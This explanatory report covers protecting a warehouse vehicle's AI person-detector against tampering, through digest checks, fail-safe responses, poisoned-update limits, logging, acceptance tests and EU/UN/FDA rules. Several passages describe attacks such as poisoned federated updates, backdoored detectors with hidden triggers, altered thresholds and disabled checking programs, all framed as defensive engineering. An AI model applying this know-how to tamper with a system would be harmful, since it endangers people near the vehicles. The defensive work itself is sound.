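A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm that a calculation was correct without repeating it or seeing the private data behind it. Proving training is much harder than proving a single output because training runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and many steps involve random numbers (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a small adapter on a fixed base as the natural place to start, because most of the weights don't change.

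*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, for such adapters with r = 8, proving one update took 16.8 seconds and 23.6 gigabytes of memory. A laptop could check the 4.1-megabyte final proof in 0.18 seconds. Proving 1,000 updates one after another would take 4.7 hours, so the proving should run on the maker's servers rather than in the vehicle.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) saves time by certifying the result of training instead of each update. Creating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. Kaizen, an earlier system that proves every update, needed 882 seconds for a single update of a smaller network. However, a proof about the result is closer to a behavioural test. It can show that the weights reach a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, but a detector with a hidden trigger might also reach that score.

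These proofs could help when a maker retrains its detector on images from many customers. Each site could confirm that the maker followed the agreed procedure without seeing the other sites' images. As with a replay, the proof wouldn't show that the images were harmless.

### Updates pooled from many vehicles

In federated learning, each vehicle calculates an update from its own images and sends only the update. The maker's server combines the updates and sends the result to the whole fleet. A signature on an update proves whose key signed it, but not that the update is good. *FedPoisonTTP* describes an attack on federated learning in which poisoned updates from some devices affect other devices that adapt during use.

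Suppose 100 vehicles each send a server a proposed change to their shared threshold. Ninety-nine propose zero and a compromised one proposes +5. If the server averages the proposals, the threshold rises by 0.05, from 0.60 to 0.65, for every vehicle. If the server first limits each proposal to 0.01 in either direction, the compromised vehicle can move the average by only 0.0001. If the server uses the median instead, the compromised vehicle can't move the threshold.

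An attacker with 30 vehicles could still move the limited average by 0.003 per round, or 0.03 in ten rounds, so the limit on total distance is needed as well. With more than half the fleet, the attacker would also control the median. Gaining that control is much easier if vehicles share a key. Each vehicle should therefore have its own key, and the server should accept only one update per key per round.

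Ignoring unusual updates can also discard good ones. A vehicle in a cold store, where everyone wears thick coats, may be the only one that needs a lower threshold. A small local correction would suit it better than a shared threshold.

The maker should test the pooled result and sign it as a new release before any vehicle uses it. The maker is less likely to find poisoned images than with central retraining, because it never sees the images.

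### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers get approval for future changes through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change that follows the plan needs no further application if the device stays safe and effective. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

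The previous version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the example of intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Each retrained version may detect slightly fewer real emergencies than the original device, within a fixed margin. Because every version is compared with the original, small losses can't add up beyond that margin over successive versions.

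In the example, retraining also lets the software predict instability before it begins. Even though this is an improvement, the maker must submit a new application to advertise it because the plan didn't include it.

US law has a similar safeguard for devices cleared by comparison with an existing product. The company must compare its device with the existing product as it was before any changes under that product's plan. A changed version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

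The FDA is also willing to consider plans for devices that update themselves automatically. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for those updates. It asks whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own site, and whether the maker has criteria for undoing an update.

Few companies use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who did the count, don't know what is holding companies back.

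Under the European Union's AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the original assessment and its technical documentation. *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed Article 43, but the European Commission's website still shows the old text, so makers should check the amended version.

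CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank on regulation, points out that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also describes cases that are hard to classify:

- An employer lowers the cut-off score in software that ranks job applicants. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same.
- A hospital's software for estimating surgical risk receives an update that its approved plan covers. A separate ward alarm sets its thresholds from those estimates, so it may become less reliable although nobody has changed it.

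The hospital case resembles the earlier case of new weights combined with an old threshold, except that the two parts come from different companies and no single manifest covers both.

In June 2026, according to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* adds that it's unclear how the exception fits with the EU's separate rules for medical devices. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which has a similar definition of substantial modification, applies from January 2027 and may matter more to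 the maker of a warehouse vehicle.

An approved plan limits the device only if its software enforces the plan. For the warehouse vehicle, the maker could add these lines to the signed manifest:

```
Value the vehicle may learn
  score correction           -0.02 to +0.02, starting at 0.00
  largest change in one day  0.005
  March test images          at most 3.6% of people missed
```

The program that adds the correction to the score should enforce the range in every frame, because an attacker may control the program that learns the correction.

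## Responding to a failed check and judging the protection adequate

A failed check shows that a value is wrong but usually not why, because a worn-out memory chip and an attacker can cause the same mismatch. A vehicle may have only about a second to react, so engineers have to choose the response to each failure in advance.

### Choosing a response

The vehicle can replace the altered value with a reserve copy. This is almost instant for a threshold, but reading 25 megabytes of weights from storage takes at least 0.25 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 75 centimetres. The vehicle must also compare the copy with the approved digest before using it. If hostile software changed the value, it could do so again a moment after the restoration, so the vehicle might allow one restoration per shift and stop at the next failure.

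If only the "person" threshold has failed its check, the safety controller can switch to a cautious fixed value, such as 0.50. In the earlier bell-curve example, the detector would then miss 0.1% of people instead of 2.3%, but the system would stop needlessly more often. The fixed value works only if the weights still match their digests. If altered weights have lowered people's average score to 0.30, a threshold of 0.50 still misses 97.7% of them.

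Slowing down helps when the detector recognises people too late. At 1 m/s the vehicle has plenty of room to stop, even if it starts braking only 2 metres from a person. If the detector can't recognise people at all, no speed is safe unless a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, can apply the brakes.

A person can also take over. *Resilience through Automated Adaptive Configuration for Distribution and Replication* (2025) describes a vehicle that hands over some driving functions when an on-board computer fails. A smartphone then gives the driver directions along the planned route. The warehouse vehicle has no driver, so somebody would have to walk over to it. A remote operator could respond faster, but might rely on pictures from the compromised computer.

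| What has failed its check | Response while moving | Before normal driving resumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" threshold, with the weights intact | Use the fixed 0.50 and slow to 1 m/s | Restore 0.60 from the signed release |
| Weights, scales or label table | Stop | Reload the whole release and run the test pictures |
| Top speed | Apply the safety controller's own limit of 1 m/s | Restore the site's signed value |
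| Braking deceleration | Stop, using a fixed value in the brake controller | Restore the value and measure a test stop |
| Camera settings | Stop | Send the settings again and read them back |
| The checking program | Stop | Have a technician inspect the vehicle |

Several checks may fail at once. *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026), about a self-driving racing car, ranks an emergency stop highest, then reduced-speed driving, then normal driving. The car uses the highest-ranked mode that any monitor signals. The warehouse vehicle could follow the same rule, because standing still is nearly always its safest option.

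### When stopping is dangerous

A stopped vehicle can be a hazard on a road. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car enters after a failure. *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that planning often ends with the manoeuvre that stops the car, even if it stops somewhere unsafe. It rates the risk of standing on a hard shoulder as slightly above the acceptable level, so the car can stay there without immediately deciding what to do next. In a worse place, it may be better to keep driving with reduced capability or move a little further before stopping. Another option is to keep the car off roads where a failure would leave it in an unacceptable position.

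After tampering, the car can keep driving safely only if it still has a trustworthy detector. A second detector in the same memory may have been tampered with too, so the reserve detector and its threshold should be on a separate computer, even if that computer can support driving only at low speeds.

If a drone fails a check in flight, cutting the motors could drop it on somebody. It might instead hover or land using a simple controller with fixed settings.

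An older design, *Guardauto* (2020), resets a failed component that has no backup and replaces one that does. In some cases it reboots the whole system. It starts the backup before shutting down the original to avoid a gap in service. On the warehouse vehicle, however, this would let an altered detector keep controlling the brakes while its replacement loads, so the vehicle should start braking first. Guardauto also keeps its response rules in configuration files, which belong in the signed manifest because an attacker could otherwise change "stop" to "continue".

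*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises most existing work for offering only a few fixed responses or ignoring how to involve people, and calls for responses that adapt to an operator's feedback. But engineers can test every fixed response before delivery, whereas a response that learns needs the same limits as any other learned value. A short fixed list seems preferable for a vehicle with an obvious safe state.

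### The QCar 2 experiment

In *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, Tsai and Hariri tested a recovery scheme on the QCar 2, a one-tenth-scale self-driving research car. They assumed that an attacker could change settings on the car's main computer but couldn't interfere with the sensors. They rated changing a detection threshold as the most severe of the nine attacks they considered, at 9.0 out of 10.

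In one test, a setting called the "stop sign count" was changed from 5 to 100 while the car was driving, and the car drove past the stop sign. The setting is apparently the number of detections the car needs before it reacts to a stop sign. At about 10 frames a second, the change would increase the detection time required from half a second to ten seconds.

The defence works as follows:

1. The main computer periodically calculates SHA-256 digests of the detector's weights, settings and scripts.
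2. It compares them with approved digests.
3. If they differ, it records the event and switches to a backup detector that engineers have already checked.
4. It restores the approved files and then returns to normal operation, without an emergency stop or a restart.

The car successfully completed 27 of 30 runs with this defence and none without it. Traffic violations fell from 16.67 to 5.56 per kilometre. That is a large improvement, but a real car that committed more than five violations per kilometre would be unusable.

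The defence worked less well at higher speeds. At 1.75 m/s, equivalent to 63 km/h for a full-size car, the car avoided a pedestrian in only one test. Each condition had five tests, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

In a later chapter in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) report that the scheme detected every change they made, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 m/s and with checks every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. This result is unsurprising, because a digest should detect every change to a file it covers. In the run they describe in detail, detection took 0.030 seconds and restoring the files took another 0.002 seconds. The earlier paper gives 0.001 seconds for each.

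These detection times can't be typical if the car checks its files once a second or less often. With a check every second, the average time from a change to the next check is half a second, and the chance that it is 0.030 seconds or less is only 3%. With a check every five seconds, the average is 2.5 seconds and the longest is 5. The attack in the detailed run began at exactly 25.00 seconds, so it may have come just before a scheduled check. In another run, the car had ten seconds between the attack and the next stop sign, long enough for a check on even the slowest schedule.

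At 3 m/s, the warehouse vehicle would travel up to 3 metres between one-second checks and up to 15 metres between five-second checks. An engineer should therefore judge such a scheme by the longest possible wait between checks plus the recovery time.

The scheme hashes files on the QCar's main computer, so it might miss a change in working memory, and an attacker who controls the computer could turn it off. For larger vehicles, Tsai and colleagues suggest checking only safety-critical files, either one after another or after events such as an update. Checks that run only after such events would miss tampering that doesn't trigger one.

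### False alarms

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles, and each makes 10 checks a second for 8 hours a day:

1,000 × 10 × 28,800 seconds = 288 million checks a day

If one check in a million raises a false alarm and every alarm stops a vehicle, the fleet makes 288 needless stops a day. At ten minutes each, dealing with them is full-time work for six people. Even if an attacker tampered with one vehicle every day, only one alarm in 289 would be genuine, so staff would probably get used to resetting vehicles without investigating.

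A digest comparison doesn't have a built-in error rate like this, because the same bytes always give the same digest. It can still raise false alarms, for instance if a program updates a setting before updating its reference digest. Monitors that check behaviour usually raise far more. Tsai and colleagues trained one to detect when a laser blinds the QCar's depth camera. At their preferred setting, it raised a false alarm for 155 of 3,893 normal samples, or 3.98%. At ten checks a second, that would average one false alarm every 2.5 seconds on each vehicle.

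Repeating a failed check before stopping the vehicle can prevent needless stops. If errors were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur once in a trillion pairs of checks, and the whole fleet would make one needless stop about every nine and a half years. The second check takes 0.1 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 30 centimetres. A faulty memory cell will often cause both checks to fail, but that is a real fault and the vehicle should stop.

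An attacker might also restore the approved value between the two checks. The vehicle should therefore slow down and record the event after the first failure, even if the second check passes. It should also stop after several isolated failures in one shift.

### Attackers who set off alarms on purpose

An attacker who can't make a vehicle hit somebody may still be able to stop it by making any change that a check detects, even flipping one bit in a harmless weight. A stopped vehicle is better than a collision, but stopping many vehicles can be expensive.

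Letting one alarm halt the whole fleet is the worst design, because an attacker who extracted the key from a single vehicle could stop all 1,000 with one false report. It is safer for an alert to make the other vehicles check themselves. Each could slow to 1 m/s, hash all its weights, and continue if the hash matches. Hashing takes about 1.2 seconds at the faster rate calculated earlier. Stopping the entire fleet should require approval from two people.

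Remote stop commands create a similar risk. An automated vehicle could receive unauthorised requests from an operator whose own systems are under attack, according to a UK presentation from April 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The operator is the carmaker's customer, so rules about managing suppliers don't cover this risk. A warehouse could limit how many vehicles one account can stop remotely, but emergency buttons on the vehicles and walls should have no such limit.

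An attacker could also cause false alarms for days in the hope that the site's operators turn the checks off. Disabling a check should therefore require the same signatures as a new release. While the alarms continue, the site can keep its vehicles working at 1 m/s under the control of their separate laser scanners.

### Evidence that survives the attacker

After a failed check, an investigator needs to know what changed, when, and what the vehicle did next. An attacker who controls the vehicle can delete that information. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the UN's cybersecurity rule for road vehicles, lists the deletion or manipulation of event logs among the threats that carmakers must consider.

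As with the log of learned updates, the vehicle should send its entries to a separate server, and do so as soon as possible. The attacker may still be able to add false entries later. An entry might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```
VEHICLE 0417   ENTRY 20638
  previous entry   6ac2...f019
  time             14:06:31.2
  release          9
  failed value     detector.weights, block 31
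  expected digest  b720...4de8
  actual digest    19fe...a3c5
  speed            3.0 m/s
  response         stop
```

A gap in the entry numbers shows that log entries are missing. The vehicle should also report once a minute even when nothing is wrong, so the server can detect when messages stop. If the vehicle is out of radio range, its safety controller can store the entries until the vehicle reconnects.

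Recording every successful check at 100 bytes each would produce 28.8 gigabytes of data a day for 288 million checks. Recording one summary per vehicle per minute instead would produce 48 megabytes.

Restoring a value quickly can destroy evidence, because the altered block may show whether a random fault flipped one bit or somebody rewrote hundreds of weights. The vehicle should first start to brake, then save that half-megabyte block before overwriting it.

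In *Beyond Histotrust* (2026), Pereira, Paulin and Hennebert describe a system that also warns other machines, meant for factories where devices from independent companies work together. When a device detects a flipped bit in its neural network's weights, it reports the change to a blockchain, a chained record that several computers keep jointly. A program on the blockchain then alerts the other devices.

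According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a second-hand summary by an AI consultancy, the device calculates a digest of the network's memory every time it uses the network and compares it with a reference in a secure area of the processor. The summary also reports that detecting the first flipped bit took 3.2 milliseconds and that the alert reached other devices in 2.4 to 7.4 seconds.

At 3 m/s, the warehouse vehicle travels about a centimetre in 3.2 milliseconds, but 7 to 22 metres while the alert spreads. The affected vehicle must therefore respond on its own, without waiting for the ledger. The 3.2-millisecond figure suggests a small network, since hashing the 25-megabyte detector would take 100 milliseconds at the speed assumed earlier.

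The ledger's main advantage is that no single company can quietly remove an alert from the record. It also keeps working if one of the computers that maintain it fails. However, the companies have to run those computers, manage a key for every device and accept a delay of several seconds. The ledger can't verify that an alert is true, so a device with a stolen key can still raise a false one. If one company owns the whole fleet, an ordinary log server that only accepts new entries is probably enough.

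Simionato, Cimino and colleagues studied moving robots that maintain a shared ledger and can communicate only with others nearby. When the robots drift apart, new entries arrive late and their copies of the ledger may disagree. In the researchers' scheme, a robot switches to a longer communication range when its newest entry is too old. A warehouse vehicle behind steel shelving could have the same problem, so it shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

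### An acceptance test

The site can test these protections before it accepts the vehicle. The tests should use a closed area and a dummy in place of a person. Each delay is the time from the change until the vehicle rejects it or starts to brake.

| Test | Expected result | Longest allowed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Send a threshold of 0.90 over the operator link, first without the key and then with it | Vehicle refuses both messages, keeps 0.60 and logs the attempts | Before the program uses the value |
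| Offer release 8 to a vehicle running release 9 | Vehicle refuses it, although the signatures are valid | Before installation |
| Combine the weights from release 8 with the threshold from release 7 | Vehicle refuses the combination | Before the vehicle moves |
| Change the weight file just after the start-up check | Detector keeps using the checked copy, and the next start-up check fails | Before the detector uses an altered weight; report by the next start |
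| Flip one bit of a weight in memory | Vehicle stops and logs the affected block | 1.2 s |
| Flip one bit of the threshold in memory | Vehicle switches to the fixed 0.50, slows down and logs the change | 0.1 s |
| Disable the checking program | Safety controller stops the vehicle | 0.5 s |
| Have one insider sign a release with a threshold of 0.90 | Vehicle refuses it because signatures are missing | Before installation |
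| Have all signers approve a release with a threshold of 0.90 | Fixed limits in the start-up-protected program reject it | Before installation |
| Have an insider submit a harmful detector for signing | Independent testers reject it; if everyone signs it, the vehicle will accept it | Before the last signature |

The 1.2 seconds comes from the earlier calculation for a person 6 metres ahead. A vehicle that checks half a megabyte per frame can take 9.9 seconds, so it fails this test.

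The tester should flip a bit that barely affects the detector's scores, because flipping one that ruins the detector could set off a behavioural monitor and hide a gap in the digest checks. The disabled-checker test is also worth repeating with a fake program that calculates its answers from a clean copy of the weights. The vehicle should take no more than 1.2 seconds to detect that the detector is using different weights.

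Each run of a timed test should begin at a random moment, to avoid the problem with the QCar's 25.00-second mark. Thirty successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the test fails less than about 10% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. That many runs are practical for memory changes because a program can make them automatically while the vehicle's wheels turn on a test stand.

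Measuring the false alarm rate takes a longer test. About 3 million checks without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. Ten vehicles can make that many checks in a little over eight hours. The vehicles should drive normally during this test, because vibration, heat and changing light may cause false alarms that wouldn't occur on a test stand.

The last row can't guarantee success, because a hidden trigger could get past the testers as well as the vehicle. The site should check that the testers are independent of the people who trained the detector.

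### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 covers road vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, including cars, trucks, trailers and motorcycles. Its current text took effect on 10 January 2025. A manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. It must also detect attacks, provide data for investigating them and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Regulation 156, described earlier, covers software updates.

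The UNECE regulation lists unauthorised changes to the settings of key functions, "such as brake data, airbag deployed threshold, etc.", as a threat. It gives access control as the mitigation and does not require digests or repeated memory checks. Carmakers must deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe", but the regulation sets no limit in seconds and doesn't specify when a vehicle should stop.

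ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles published in 2021, describes how to identify what needs protection, assess the threats and decide what to do about them. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that the requirements of Regulation 155 closely match the standard. The standard helps a carmaker organise and document its work, but the company must choose the checks, safe states and acceptable delays itself.

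The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to the warehouse vehicle. It covers most connected products sold in the EU, but excludes road vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must, based on a risk assessment, protect data, programs and configuration against changes and "report on corruptions". They must also keep essential functions available after an incident, which makes it harder to justify a design in which one false alert can halt a fleet.

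Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The first warning is due within 24 hours. This duty covers products already on the market.

The Act requires protection against changes "not authorised by the user", but a user might deliberately raise the threshold to reduce needless stops, so the maker still needs its own limits on the threshold. The Act also requires products to record relevant activity, such as changes to data, but lets the user opt out. The warehouse should keep this logging on, and the vehicle should report any attempt to disable it.

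Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Providers must take suitable measures against attacks such as data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but doesn't prescribe a particular response to a failed check.

The Digital Omnibus, which postponed these duties to 2027 and 2028, is now in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Article 15 may not apply directly to the warehouse vehicle, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Road vehicles were already in that part of the Act. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation through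 further legislation that applies from 2 August 2028 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*).

For products covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer still has to show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

| Rule | Date | Does it apply to the warehouse vehicle? | What the manufacturer still decides |
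|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Current text in force since 10 January 2025 | No, only to road vehicles | Detection delay, safe state and type of integrity check |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published in 2021 | Only if the maker chooses to use it | Which risks to accept and how to reduce the others |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Yes, if sold in the EU | How to detect corruption and keep essential functions available |
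| AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Not directly; related machinery rules due from 2 August 2028 | Suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and security |

None of these rules sets a maximum detection delay or false-alarm rate for the vehicle. The warehouse should write both limits and the acceptance tests into its purchase contract, and repeat the relevant tests after every release that changes the detector, the checking program or the safety controller.
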